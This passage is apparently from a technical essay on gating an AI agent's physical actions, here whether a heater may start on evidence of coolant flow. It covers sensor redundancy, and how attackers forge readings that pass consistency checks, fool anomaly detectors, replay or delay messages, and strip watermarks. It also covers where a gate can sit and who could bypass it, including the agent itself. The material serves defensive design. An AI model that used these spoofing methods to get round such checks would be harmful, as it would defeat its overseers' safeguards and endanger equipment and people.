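The earlier calculation assumed a 90% chance of flow, a 1% sensor error rate and a 5% chance that the channel was forged and would always report "flowing". After one report of "flowing", there was still a 0.66% chance that there was no flow, and nine more such reports barely reduced it.

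Now let the second report come from a separate channel, with its own 1% error rate and its own independent 5% chance of forgery. When there is no flow, each channel reports "flowing" with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595. When there is flow, the probability is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9905. Independence allows the agent to multiply:

- No flow, both report "flowing": 0.1 × 0.0595² = 0.00035
- Flow, both report "flowing": 0.9 × 0.9905² = 0.88298

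The remaining doubt is 0.00035 ÷ (0.00035 + 0.88298), or about 0.04%. A single reading from a second channel reduced the doubt far more than nine readings from the first.

That figure depends on the optimistic assumption that the attacker's chances of forging the two channels are unrelated. Someone who has forged the first channel to hide a closed valve has a strong reason to try to forge the second. The table shows how much doubt remains under other assumptions when both reports are favourable.

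| Second reading | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| Flow meter on the same gateway, so that any forgery covers both | 0.56% |
| Flow meter that the attacker also forges in half of all attacks on the first | 0.29% |
| Motor current on a separate channel, normal in 20% of cases without flow | 0.16% |
| Flow meter on a fully separate channel | 0.04% |

The input values are invented, so only the ranking matters. A clamp on the pump's cable is worth more here than a second flow meter if the clamp has its own route to whatever makes the decision and the second meter shares a gateway with the first, even though the clamp measures flow much less well.

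If the first report shows flow and the second shows none, the chance that there is no flow rises to about 40%, which is easily enough to leave the heater off. However, requiring two favourable reports causes more unnecessary stops. When coolant is flowing, the agent would wrongly refuse to heat in about 1.9% of runs, compared with just under 1% with one sensor.

### Failures with a common cause

Engineers studied this problem long before anyone worried about forgery. They call it common-cause failure, meaning that one cause disables several components that were supposed to back each other up. Risk assessments of nuclear plants have repeatedly found it to be a main reason redundant systems fail. The NRC, which regulates nuclear power in the United States, groups components that are alike in such things as mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, because the same cause is likely to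 disable them all. Two flow meters that the same technician calibrated on the same afternoon would belong in one group.

The simplest way to put a number on this is the beta-factor model, which the safety standard IEC 61508 suggests. Let Q be the probability that one sensor is wrong, and let β be the fraction of those failures that affect all the sensors together. For two sensors,

P(both wrong) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

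Suppose each of two sensors is wrong 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are wrong at once 0.01² = 0.0001, or 0.01%, of the time. If a tenth of each sensor's failures affect both sensors, the probability rises to 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108, or about 0.11%. The first term covers the shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With this modest amount of sharing, both sensors are wrong together about eleven times as often as they would be if their failures were independent.

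| Arrangement | Chance that all sensors are wrong |
|---|---|
| Two sensors, β = 0 | 0.01% |
| Two sensors, β = 0.1 | 0.11% |
| Three sensors, β = 0.1 | 0.10% |
| Two sensors with half the error rate, β = 0.1 | 0.05% |
| Two sensors, β = 0.01 | 0.02% |

Adding a third identical sensor barely helps, because the shared failures affect it too. Separating the two existing sensors so that they share only 1% of failures helps more than either adding a third sensor or using a more accurate pair.

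The model is crude because it treats the sensors as identical and assumes that a shared failure always reaches all of them. It also covers only accidents, so an estimate of β from maintenance records does not apply to an intruder who has the gateway password, for whom β is effectively 1.

### How many sensors does it take?

If two flow meters on the same pipe show 2.3 and 0 litres a minute, at least one is wrong, but the two readings alone aren't enough to tell which. If a third meter shows 0, and at most one of the three is wrong, then the 2.3 reading is wrong.

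*Linear system security* (Tang, Kuijper and colleagues, 2017) turns this into a general rule. It defines a system's security index, δ, as the fewest sensors whose readings can change when the system moves away from rest. An attacker who alters fewer than δ sensors always leaves a detectable inconsistency, and if the attacker alters fewer than δ/2, the true readings can also be recovered. In the paper's example, a system has seven sensors and an index of 5, so an attacker must alter five sensors to escape detection but only three to prevent a unique correction. Two flow meters on one pipe have an index of 2, so one false reading can be detected but not corrected. Adding a third meter raises the index to 3, which makes one false reading correctable.

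Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, give the condition for a system that changes over time. They describe it by

x(t+1) = A x(t) and y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

Here x is the true state, the matrix A describes how the state changes from one moment to the next, and the matrix C gives the reading that each sensor should produce. The vector e holds whatever the attacker adds, and it is zero for every sensor that the attacker does not control. The attacker may add numbers of any size but controls the same sensors throughout. It is possible to recover the state from T rounds of readings, whichever q sensors the attacker controls, if and only if

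|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CAᵀ⁻¹z)| > 2q for every z ≠ 0

The exponent in the last term is T − 1. The symbol supp means the set of sensors with a non-zero entry, and z is the difference between two possible states. The formula requires any two different states to produce different readings on more than 2q sensors at some point during the T rounds.

The flow meters illustrate why the factor is two. Suppose the correct readings for "flow" and "no flow" differ on only 2q sensors. If coolant is flowing, the attacker can make q of them show 0. If it is not, the attacker can make the other q show 2.3. Every sensor then shows the same reading in both cases, so no calculation can tell them apart. With two meters and q = 1, this is the conflict between 2.3 and 0.

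So q must be less than half the number of sensors, and no method can recover the truth once an attacker controls half of them. Fawzi and colleagues also prove that more rounds of readings stop helping once T reaches the number of quantities in x, which fits the earlier finding about rereading one sensor. For almost all choices of A and C, in the mathematical sense, the best possible q is achievable, which is one false sensor out of three or four and two out of five. Ordinary plumbing can easily be an exception. If the third sensor is a thermometer on the laboratory wall, a change in flow alters only two readings, and one forged flow meter cannot be identified.

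In this model, an attack on a sensor is the same as an attack on the link that carries its reading. Three flow meters on one gateway therefore count as three separate sensors when one meter sticks, but an intruder in the gateway can alter all three readings, which makes the number of attacked sensors, q, equal to 3.

If two flow meters disagree before heating starts, the agent can leave the heater off without knowing which is right. A third meter mainly helps keep the installation running. If each meter independently errs 1% of the time, requiring two meters to agree that there is flow gives a false go-ahead 0.01% of the time when there is no flow, and wrongly blocks about 2% of good runs. A majority vote among three meters reduces the blocked runs to 0.03% but raises the false go-aheads to 0.03%.

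### False data that passes every consistency check

A defence that compares all the readings with a model of the installation, and raises an alarm if they do not fit, can't catch false readings chosen to fit the model. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) show this for power grids in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*.

Power companies estimate the state of a grid from many meters, using

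z = Hx + e

where z is the list of meter readings, x is the list of unknown quantities, H gives the reading each meter should show for a given state, and e is ordinary measurement error. The control centre calculates the best-fitting state,

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

in which W gives more weight to the more accurate meters. It then looks at the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the part of the readings that the best-fitting state cannot explain. A residual larger than some threshold indicates bad data. According to Liu and colleagues, every existing method of detecting bad measurements in this linear model relied on that test.

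Now an attacker adds a list of false amounts, a, to the readings, and chooses a = Hc for some list c. The new estimate is

x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWHc = x̂ + c

because the matrices in front of c cancel. The new residual is

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old residual exactly. The estimate has moved by c, an amount of the attacker's choosing, and the test gives the same result as before. What the attacker has done is to replace the readings with those that a different, perfectly possible state would have produced.

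Suppose a main pipe splits into a heater branch and a second cooling loop, with a flow meter on each of the three pipes. There are two unknown flows, and the readings should satisfy main = heater + second. Suppose also that the heater is actually getting only 0.3 litres a minute.

| Case | Main pipe | Heater branch | Second branch | Main minus the two branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 2.6 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
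| Attacker alters the heater meter | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | −2.0 |
| Attacker alters both branch meters | 2.6 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Altering one meter breaks the balance, so the check detects it. The check doesn't show which meter is false, because a main flow of 4.6 would fit the readings as well as a flow of 0.3 in either branch. Three meters aren't enough to identify one false reading here because there are two unknowns. In the last row, the attacker chooses c = (2, −2), which gives a = Hc = (0, 2, −2). The main meter's reading is genuine, the flows add up, and the heater appears to have plenty of coolant.

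With m meters and n unknown quantities, there are m − n spare measurements. Liu and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always build such an attack. In the branched pipe, m − n is 1, so controlling any two meters is enough. If all three meters were on the heater branch, there would be one unknown, and the attacker would have to alter all three readings by the same amount.

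In large systems, an attacker often needs far fewer. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues could usually introduce a chosen error into a chosen quantity by altering only 10 meters. When any error would do, an ordinary PC found a suitable set of four meters in about a tenth of a second.

They also point out that the attack is difficult. The attacker needs to know the grid's current layout, which changes often and which normally only control centres have, and must tamper with meters in protected places. Experienced operators might notice something odd. The linear model is also only an approximation for large grids. These obstacles offer little protection to the coolant installation, which has a fixed layout of three pipes that anyone can work out by looking, and where the flows add up exactly.

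Tolerances let an attacker who controls one sensor shift the result slightly. Suppose the harness requires a flow of at least 2 litres a minute, accepts two flow meters that differ by up to 0.3, and uses their average. If the true flow is 1.9, the attacker can raise one reading to 2.2, and the average of 2.05 passes. Requiring both meters to read at least 2 prevents this.

Simple range checks are weaker still. *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning enabled Predictive Analytics* (Mode, Calyam and Hoque, 2019) used simulated data from aircraft engines with 21 sensors each. The attack changed the readings of three sensors but kept every value within the limits a manufacturer's data sheet would give. The false values strongly distorted three neural networks' predictions of how long an engine would last.

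### Do anomaly detectors use the physics?

The attack on consistency checks assumes that the detector has a correct model of the equipment. Many detectors instead learn what is normal from recorded data. To test whether they also learn the physics, Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, fed readings that no real plant would produce to four such detectors from leading security conferences.

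Their attacker sits between the plant's controllers and the detector, has recorded some normal operation, and knows neither the physics nor the detector's alarm threshold. While something is going wrong in the plant, the attacker replaces sensor readings with each sensor's long-term average, random noise with the right average and spread, or a replay of normal readings. The data came from a room-sized water treatment testbed in Singapore, a simulator of it, and a simulated water distribution network. The table gives the detector's recall (the fraction of abnormal moments it flagged) when the attacker could replace every reading the detector used.

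| What the detector examines | No spoofing | Constant | Noise | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, against its usual pattern | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Learned rules linking sensors and actuators | 0.47 | below 0.001 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| One sensor, against a forecast from its recent past | 0.28 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.005 |
| Three sensors together, at two moments | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

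A flat line defeated three of the four detectors, even though water levels and pressures in a working plant keep changing. Erba and Tippenhauer remark that a human operator would easily spot these forgeries. The detector with learned rules failed because many of its rules applied only when something happened, such as a pump starting, so constant readings left it with no rule to check. In the form shown in the table, noise defeated only the first detector, but halving the spread of the noise also defeated the forecasting detector, whose recall fell to 0.005.

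A second measurement helps only if the software compares it with the first. The detector with learned rules was supposed to notice when sensors contradicted each other, but an attacker who held 4 of the 43 signals constant, or replayed them, reduced its recall to about 0.01. When the attacker manipulated only three signals, recall was still 0.36 or 0.37. The other 39 readings were genuine and presumably contained evidence of the problem, but the detector did not use it.

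The detector that withstood the forgeries used readings from three sensors at two moments, 100 time steps apart. To find out why it worked, Erba and Tippenhauer retrained it on fewer inputs. When they used the three sensors at a single moment, constant readings at each sensor's median reduced its recall from 1.00 to 0. When they used one sensor at two moments, all three kinds of forgery succeeded. Training it only on normal data made no difference. The detector therefore worked because it checked the relations between sensors in combination with their changes over time.

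These results warrant caution. Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild two of the detectors from published descriptions, and they could not reproduce the original results for the one with learned rules, even using the original data. They inferred another detector's alarm threshold from a graph. Two detectors caught fewer than half of the abnormal moments even before any spoofing. The successful detector monitored only three simulated sensors, so it may not repeat its perfect score in a larger plant.

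In the coolant installation, a program should compare the flow, the motor current and the temperatures with each other, including how they change after the pump starts. A flow of exactly 2.30 in every reading is suspicious because a real meter fluctuates, although an attacker can add a little noise. The best detector failed completely when the attacker replayed all three sensors, but its recall was 0.77 when the attacker could replay only two and 0.96 with only one.

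## How can delayed and replayed readings be detected?

Even with two independent, accurate flow meters, an agent can act on their readings too late, because the coolant may stop while the agent is deliberating. In computer security, this is called a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts as though it still held.

### How old can a reading be?

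Suppose the flow meter takes a reading of 2.3 litres a minute at time 0. The reading is a seconds old when the agent receives it. The agent then deliberates for d seconds, and the heater comes on u seconds after the agent sends the command, so heating starts at time a + d + u. Let L be the shortest time in which the flow could fall below 2 litres a minute after that reading. If the reading is correct, the agent can rely on it when heating starts only if

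a + d + u < L

If a reading is 4 seconds old, the agent deliberates for 12 seconds and actuation takes 1 second, the action is completed 17 seconds after the measurement. That is too late if the flow can fail in 10 seconds. Even delivering the reading instantly wouldn't be enough, because deliberation and actuation alone take 13 seconds.

Twelve seconds is a long but realistic time for an agent to deliberate. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured the delay between a screenshot and the resulting mouse or keyboard action for a desktop agent running Claude Opus 4.6. Over ten tasks, the delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

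Each installation needs its own L, which can be calculated by dividing the safety margin by the fastest rate at which the flow can fall. Here the margin is 2.3 − 2 = 0.3 litres a minute. If the worst plausible fault is a slow leak that reduces the flow by 0.03 litres a minute every second, L is 0.3 ÷ 0.03 = 10 seconds. But if a valve can shut off the flow steadily over one second, the flow drops below the limit after about 0.13 seconds. No LLM agent can react that quickly, so the heater needs a faster safeguard.

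The rule also covers only the start of heating. After that, something has to detect a loss of flow and cut the power before the heater overheats.

In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) studied how quickly approvals expire in five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a program that assigns jobs to computers. As in the rule above, they counted age from the measurement, not from the approval. When eight simulation steps passed between check and action, 3.4% to 24.7% of initially correct approvals were no longer valid. The researchers then added a filter that estimates how long each approval will last by dividing the safety margin by the average recent change in the measured value. With the filter, the range fell to 0–1.8%.

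A fixed age limit is simpler but can be wasteful. In the one system where Shraga and colleagues measured performance, a fixed limit lowered the average reward from −960 to −1,200, while their filter left it unchanged. However, recent change does not predict sudden failures well. If a flow had been steady for an hour, the filter would approve its latest reading for a long time, even if someone were about to close a valve. Shraga and colleagues acknowledge that an abrupt change can outpace the estimate, and they excluded deliberate manipulation from the study. For the heater, the worst-case rate is a better basis for L.

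### Checking again just before the step

Deliberation is usually the easiest term to shorten. After the agent decides, the harness can take a new reading and switch on the heater only if the flow is still sufficient. If the new reading is half a second old and actuation takes a second, the total falls from 17 seconds to 1.5 seconds.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested this idea on agents that use web browsers. They changed pages while ten open-source agents were planning, for example by raising a price after the agent had decided to buy. All ten acted on outdated data. The team then modified one agent to check for page changes immediately before each action. Changes misled this agent in all 14 test cases without the check and, over ten runs of each case, in none with it. About 0.13 seconds still separated the check from the action, so a change in that interval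 could go undetected. Prompting the model to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference.

That last result is a good reason to leave the timing to ordinary code. *ChronoState* (2026) also cites research on agents that ignore the time elapsed between turns and rely too much on old context. A harness avoids these problems because it calculates the elapsed time by subtracting one timestamp from another.

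Jiang and colleagues' check cancels the action after any relevant change to the page, which would be too strict for a flow that always fluctuates a little. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between checking whether a record has changed and checking whether the condition that matters still holds. In the coolant installation, a drop in flow from 2.3 to 2.2 litres a minute is a change, but the condition for heating still holds.

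The first study of time-of-check to time-of-use weaknesses in LLM agents was Lilienthal and Hong's *Mind the Gap* (2025). They began with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, messaging, travel and office software. They removed the tasks about injected instructions and those that needed only one tool call, which left 66. In 56 of these, they judged by hand that one call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumed that it had not changed. The agent mainly ran GPT-4o. They tried three defences:

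| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | A model rewords the user's request to discourage plans with a gap between check and use | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| State monitoring | GPT-4o labels risky pairs of tools in advance, and a program stops the agent when it is about to use such a pair | Detected 25% of vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% in the agent's plans |
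| Tool fusing | One combined tool carries out both calls | The average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the messaging tasks |
| All three | | Executed runs with a weakness fell from 12% to 8%, and the gap from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds |

The study counted opportunities for an attack, not successful attacks. It isn't clear why only 12% of executed runs contained a weakness when 55 of 66 plans did. A fall from 12% to 8% of 66 runs is only about three runs. Tool fusing has the most convincing result because it removes the model's reasoning between the two calls.

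All of these tasks involve software. A fused tool for the coolant installation would read the flow and switch on the heater in one call, but the sensor would still need time to measure and the heater would need time to respond. There is little other research. The 2026 review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* lists only two papers on this type of weakness, the 2025 study and the one on browser agents.

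An agent can also check too early. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) calls an observation premature if the agent makes it before the effect of its last action is complete. The pipe takes eight seconds to fill, so a reading at three seconds may be new and accurate but doesn't show whether the pump has worked.

### Proving where and when a reading originated

The timing rule is useful only if the harness knows a reading's true age, which an attacker can hide. *IoT Phantom-Delay Attacks*, by Fu, Zeng and colleagues, describes attackers who hold back messages to and from household devices without losing any messages or causing a connection to time out, so nothing raises an alert. All 50 popular devices tested were vulnerable. According to *MP-Mediator*, a later defence against these attacks, the delays can last from several seconds to hours, and attackers can also use them to reorder messages.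 *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) cites earlier work showing that TLS, the usual encryption for internet connections, does not stop such delays by itself.

Four mechanisms each provide part of the missing proof. The first is a message authentication code, a short tag that the sensor computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver recomputes the tag with the same key and rejects the message if the two tags differ. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues explain in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that an attacker who alters the message is unlikely to produce a valid tag without the key. A valid tag proves that someone with the key created exactly this message at some time. It stops forgery, but not replay, delay or reordering, because a recorded message keeps its valid tag. Anyone who can check the tag can also create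 one, so the agent should not have access to the key. A digital signature avoids this problem by using a private key to sign messages and a public key to check them.

Sequence numbers let the receiver detect replayed and reordered readings. The sensor numbers its messages, the authentication code covers the number, and the receiver accepts only numbers higher than the last one it accepted. A gap in the numbers reveals a missing message. Sequence numbers don't reveal delay, because the numbering is still correct if an attacker holds back every message for a minute and releases them in the right order.

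A trusted timestamp proves when the sensor took a reading, as long as it records the time of measurement and not the time of sending. The receiver can then calculate the reading's age, a, and apply the timing rule, which stops replays and delays that exceed the age limit. An attacker can still repeat or reorder very recent messages unless the receiver also requires each timestamp to be later than the last. The sensor's and receiver's clocks must also agree. If the receiver's clock is 20 seconds behind the sensor's, a reading 20 seconds old looks new. Attackers can cause such errors by delaying the messages that synchronise the clocks.

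A challenge value, or nonce, removes the need for synchronized clocks. The receiver sends a random number, and the sensor takes a new reading and returns both under one authentication code. Because nobody could have known the number in advance, the sensor must have created the reply after the request. The receiver times the exchange on its own clock, so a reply that arrives within half a second contains a reading at most half a second old. This stops replay and any delay beyond the receiver's deadline. It also prevents the harness from mistaking a late reply to one request for the answer to another. If the deadline passes, the harness can ask again, since repeating a reading has no physical effect.

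The sensor has to take the reading after it receives the challenge. Otherwise, a driver can pass the test with old data by attaching the challenge number to a stored value. Microsoft's *RFC 9334 RATS Architecture Alignment* (2025) records a similar gap in a toolkit for governing agents, where a challenge tied each response to its request but did not explicitly prove that the evidence in the response was fresh. The underlying standard, Birkholz's *RATS Arch & Terms* (2023), lists three ways to show freshness, which are synchronised clocks, nonces and epoch IDs. An epoch ID is a value that a server changes at intervals and that devices include in their messages.

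A reading with a valid signature can still mislead if it arrives late. Suppose the flow meter signs a reading of 2.3 litres a minute, a valve closes five seconds later, and an attacker holds the message back until 30 seconds after it was signed. The signature is valid, the sequence number is the next one expected, and the meter did measure 2.3 litres a minute, so the delay can be detected only from the reading's age.

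If an attacker deceives the sensor itself, the reading is false but its age is correct. Weerakkody and colleagues give the example of someone who heats a temperature sensor locally. The sensor measures its own temperature correctly, signs the result and responds to every challenge on time. If an attacker used interference to make a flow meter show 2.3, that reading would also pass all four tests. So would a false value introduced before signing. If the gateway, rather than the meter, signs the readings, an intruder in the gateway can sign any value.

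Some industrial protocols without built-in authentication have an extension that adds it. Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro (2016), in *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks*, give DNP3 as an example.

### Testing whether the reading responds

Stopping the pump and checking whether the flow reading falls can expose a simple forgery. In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a way to run this kind of test continuously to detect replay attacks. In *TRUST Security Seminar*, Sinopoli compares these attacks to intruders playing a recording on a security camera's monitor. If a guard could make a lamp in the room flicker at random, the recording would not show the same flicker. Physical watermarking applies this idea to control systems.

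The method extends the earlier model of a changing system by including the control input:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t) and y(t) = C x(t) + v(t)

As before, x is the true state and y the sensor readings. The new term u(t) is the command to the equipment, B describes its effect, and w and v are random disturbances and measurement noise. The watermark is a small secret signal Δu(t), drawn at random with an average of zero, which the controller adds to the command u*(t) that it would otherwise send:

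u(t) = u*(t) + Δu(t)

An estimator predicts each reading from earlier readings and commands. The residual r(t) is the reading minus this prediction. The detector combines the last N residuals into one number,

g(t) = Σ r(i)ᵀ S⁻¹ r(i), for i from t − N + 1 to t

where S is the residuals' normal covariance, a measure of how much they usually vary. With a single sensor, each term is the squared residual divided by its usual variance, so g averages about 10 when N is 10. The detector raises an alarm when g exceeds a chosen threshold.

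Without a watermark, this test often misses a replay because the estimator keeps updating its estimates with the old readings, and its predictions soon fit the recording. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) shows that the alarm rate under attack then falls to the ordinary false-alarm rate. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) notes that this happens when the combined system of controller and estimator is stable. If it is unstable, errors grow and eventually expose the attack.

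With a watermark, the residual during a replay becomes

r(t) = r′(t) − (a term that dies away) − C Σ Mⁱ B [Δu(t−1−i) − Δu′(t−1−i)]

Here r′ and Δu′ are the residual and watermark from the time of the recording, and M describes how quickly the effect of past commands fades. The sum runs over the steps since the attack began. The first term looks normal. The last term is the difference between the current and recorded watermarks, which keeps changing at random and pushes g up.

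A simpler version would work for the coolant installation. Ordinary code chooses random moments and, at each one, sets the pump slightly above or below its normal speed with equal probability. The change moves the flow by only about 0.1 litres a minute, so the flow stays above 2. The code waits long enough for the flow to respond, then reads it.

| Time | Pump speed | Live reading (litres a minute) | Replayed reading (litres a minute) |
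|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | Higher | 2.41 | 2.20 |
| 11 s | Lower | 2.19 | 2.21 |
| 15 s | Lower | 2.20 | 2.40 |
| 24 s | Higher | 2.40 | 2.19 |

The recording matches the second setting by chance. The probability of matching ten settings in a row is 1 in 2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. A genuine reading that arrives 30 seconds late also fails, because it reflects settings that are no longer current. The code should choose the settings with a proper random number generator, since a language model's choices are more predictable and might be readable in its log.

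Ten settings would take about a minute at this pace, and the flow can fail in 10 seconds. The test can therefore detect a replay already running before the heater comes on, but the harness still needs a fresh reading when heating starts.

### What watermarking costs and what it misses

The random signal, or watermark, makes control less precise. Engineers often measure this with a cost that combines the squared deviations from the target and the effort spent on control. Weerakkody and colleagues simulated two pumps that control the water levels in a four-tank system. In one detection demonstration, averaged over 1,000 trials, the watermark raised this cost by 30%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. According to *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016), both the cost and a lower bound on the information available for detecting a replay grow linearly with the watermark's variance.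 A simulated example in that paper allows the cost to rise by 40%.

These percentages don't apply to the coolant installation, where small variations above 2 litres a minute are harmless. But if the normal flow were only 2.05 litres a minute, a drop of 0.1 would violate the prerequisite by taking the flow below 2.

The method depends on keeping the watermark secret. Rubio-Hernán and colleagues consider an attacker who can read both the commands and the sensor messages. By comparing the two, the attacker learns how the equipment responds, extracts the watermark and adds the corresponding response to the recording. If the extraction is exact, the difference in the last term of the equation is zero and the detector detects nothing unusual. To counter this attack, the researchers propose using several watermarks. In testbed experiments reported in *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017),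 a watermark with constant statistical properties exposed a simple replay, but the detector mostly stayed below its threshold when the attacker had learned the system's parameters. A watermark with changing properties did only slightly better.

This is a serious weakness if the pump commands and flow readings pass through the same gateway, because an intruder there can read both. It would help to run a separate wire to the pump or to encrypt the commands so that the gateway cannot read them.

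Some attackers don't need to know the watermark. Suppose someone partly closes a valve, so the flow falls from 2.3 to 1.9 litres a minute, and adds 0.4 to every genuine reading. The reported flow still rises and falls with the pump speed, so it still carries the watermark. Weerakkody and colleagues confirm that watermarking fails against attacks whose effect on the residual does not depend on the commands. They suggest adding components and sensors whose behaviour changes on a secret schedule, which the attacker would also have to imitate. That may be excessive for a pump and a heater, where a second measurement on a separate channel is probably easier.

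*Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) develops a general version of the method, which identifies sensors that give false readings by tracing the secret signal around the whole control loop. *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020) reports that researchers have used it on a laboratory process-control system and a real self-driving vehicle. The survey notes that the method only detects an attack, so designers must also decide how the system should respond. In the coolant installation, an alarm should switch off the heater and leave the pump running.

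The table compares the defences, assuming the attacker does not have the secret key. The sequence number, timestamp and challenge value each include an authentication code.

| Defence | Forged value | Replay | Delay | Reordering | Physically deceived sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New reading just before heating | No | No | Removes only the agent's own delay | No | No |
| Authentication code alone | Stops it | No | No | No | No |
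| Sequence number | Stops it | Stops it | No | Stops it | No |
| Trusted timestamp | Stops it | Stops it beyond the age limit | Stops it beyond the age limit | Stops it if times must increase | No |
| Challenge value with a deadline | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it beyond the deadline | Stops it | No |
| Physical watermark | Detects it if the value does not follow the pump | Detects it if the watermark stays secret | Detects it if longer than the normal response time | May detect it | Detects it if the reading does not follow the pump |
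| Second measurement on a separate channel | Detects a conflict | Detects a conflict | Detects a conflict once the flow has changed | May detect a conflict | Detects a conflict if the second sensor is unaffected |

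## What can block a step until its prerequisites are proved?

A gate is code or hardware that either carries out or blocks each step the agent requests. The gate, not the agent, has to control the heater's power and release it only when the evidence of coolant flow is good enough. A second flow meter or a watermark can provide information, but it doesn't protect the equipment if the agent can still switch on the heater while the readings disagree.

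### A gate with three possible results

For each prerequisite, the gate below requires four things: the value must be in range, the reading's age must be under a set limit, the value must have held for a minimum time, and an independent source must agree with it.

```
check(p):
    if p has fewer than two sources on separate channels:
        return UNKNOWN
    for each source s of p:
        R = authenticated readings from s over the last p.hold seconds
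        if R has a gap longer than p.max_age, counting up to now:
            result[s] = UNKNOWN
        else if the newest reading in R is outside s.range:
            result[s] = REFUTED
        else if any reading in R is outside s.range:
            result[s] = UNKNOWN
        else:
            result[s] = PROVED
    if any result is REFUTED:  return REFUTED
    if every result is PROVED: return PROVED
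    return UNKNOWN

request(step):
    if check(p) is PROVED for every prerequisite p of step:
        start step
        while step is running:
            if check(p) is not PROVED for some p:
                stop step, enter step.safe_state, tell the agent why
    else:
        enter step.safe_state, tell the agent why
```

In the coolant installation, the sources could be the flow meter and a clamp that measures the pump's current, each with its own route to the gate. Suppose the holding time is 10 seconds, the age limit is 1 second, and the pipe takes 8 seconds to fill.

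| Time since pump start | Flow meter | Pump current | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0 | Normal | Refuted |
| 12 s | 2.3 litres a minute for the last 4 s | Normal | Unknown, because the flow has not held long enough |
| 18 s | 2.3 for the last 10 s | Normal for the last 10 s | Proved |
| 18 s, meter silent since 14 s | 2.3 at last report | Normal | Unknown |
| 18 s, coupling broken, flow reading forged | 2.3 for the last 10 s | Too low | Refuted |

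"Proved" means only that the evidence met the four requirements. An attacker who forges both sources convincingly can still get the heater switched on.

The "unknown" result guards against an easy programming mistake. A program that blocks heating only when it reads a flow below 2 litres a minute will allow heating when the meter sends nothing. Both "refuted" and "unknown" keep the heater off, but somebody should look for a closed valve after "refuted", while the agent may only need to wait or request another reading after "unknown".

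The gate starts the step itself, because an agent told that the flow was proved could act on that long after the flow had stopped. The gate also repeats the check while the heater is on. If the normal flow were close to the limit, noise in the meter's readings would interrupt heating too often, so designers usually require a slightly higher flow to start heating than to continue it, for example 2.2 litres a minute rather than 2.0.

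A gate checks only the conditions someone has written down, and people sometimes write down the wrong ones. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for physical equipment, cites an analysis of failed robot episodes from the OpenRUA project. In about a quarter of them, the robot's instruction omitted or contradicted the success condition. In the coolant installation, a rule about flow in the main pipe would be this kind of mistake if a second loop takes half the coolant before it reaches the heater.

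### Waiting without causing harm

When a gate blocks a step, the state the equipment is left in can itself be dangerous. A waiting state is safe if the equipment can stay in it for a known time without harm, whichever of the doubtful readings turns out to be true.

Before heating, this means the heater is off and the pump is running. This state needs a time limit, because many pumps overheat if they run dry or push against a closed valve. If heating has already begun, the gate should switch off the heater and keep the pump running until the metal is cool. Stopping everything at once would remove the cooling while the heater is still hot, as in the forged-fault example earlier. A leak needs a different response, because a running pump would empty the reservoir onto the floor.

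Engineers can estimate how much time there is to reach the safe state. Without coolant, a 1-kilowatt heater surrounded by about a kilogram of steel warms by roughly 2 °C a second (1,000 joules a second divided by about 490 joules per °C). If it normally runs at 80 °C and is damaged at 200 °C, the damage occurs about 60 seconds after the flow stops. Safety engineers call this interval the process safety time. Detecting the fault and cutting the power must together take less time than that, with some margin for heat still leaving the element.

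Some steps can't be paused safely. A chemical reaction that produces heat still needs coolant when the controller can no longer rely on the flow meter. Here the gate must come before the last reversible step, such as adding the reagent, and require proof that cooling will last for the whole reaction. If doubt arises later, the controller should default to maximum cooling.

An attacker who can fake feedback that reports a problem can also keep an installation waiting. The delay may spoil a sample, but it shouldn't damage a heater if the waiting state stays safe until a person arrives.

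### Where the gate can sit

The same rule, "no heating without flow", can sit in several places. Each has different evidence, and different people could get around it.

| Position | Evidence available | Who could bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Whatever text reaches the model | The model, or anyone who can add text to its input |
| Harness | Results from all the tools, timed on the harness's own clock | Anyone who can edit the harness, which may include the agent, or any program that contacts the heater directly |
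| Driver or tool server | Usually the readings of one device | Anyone who replaces the driver or has another route to the device |
| Device controller | Signals wired into that controller | Anyone allowed to reprogram it |
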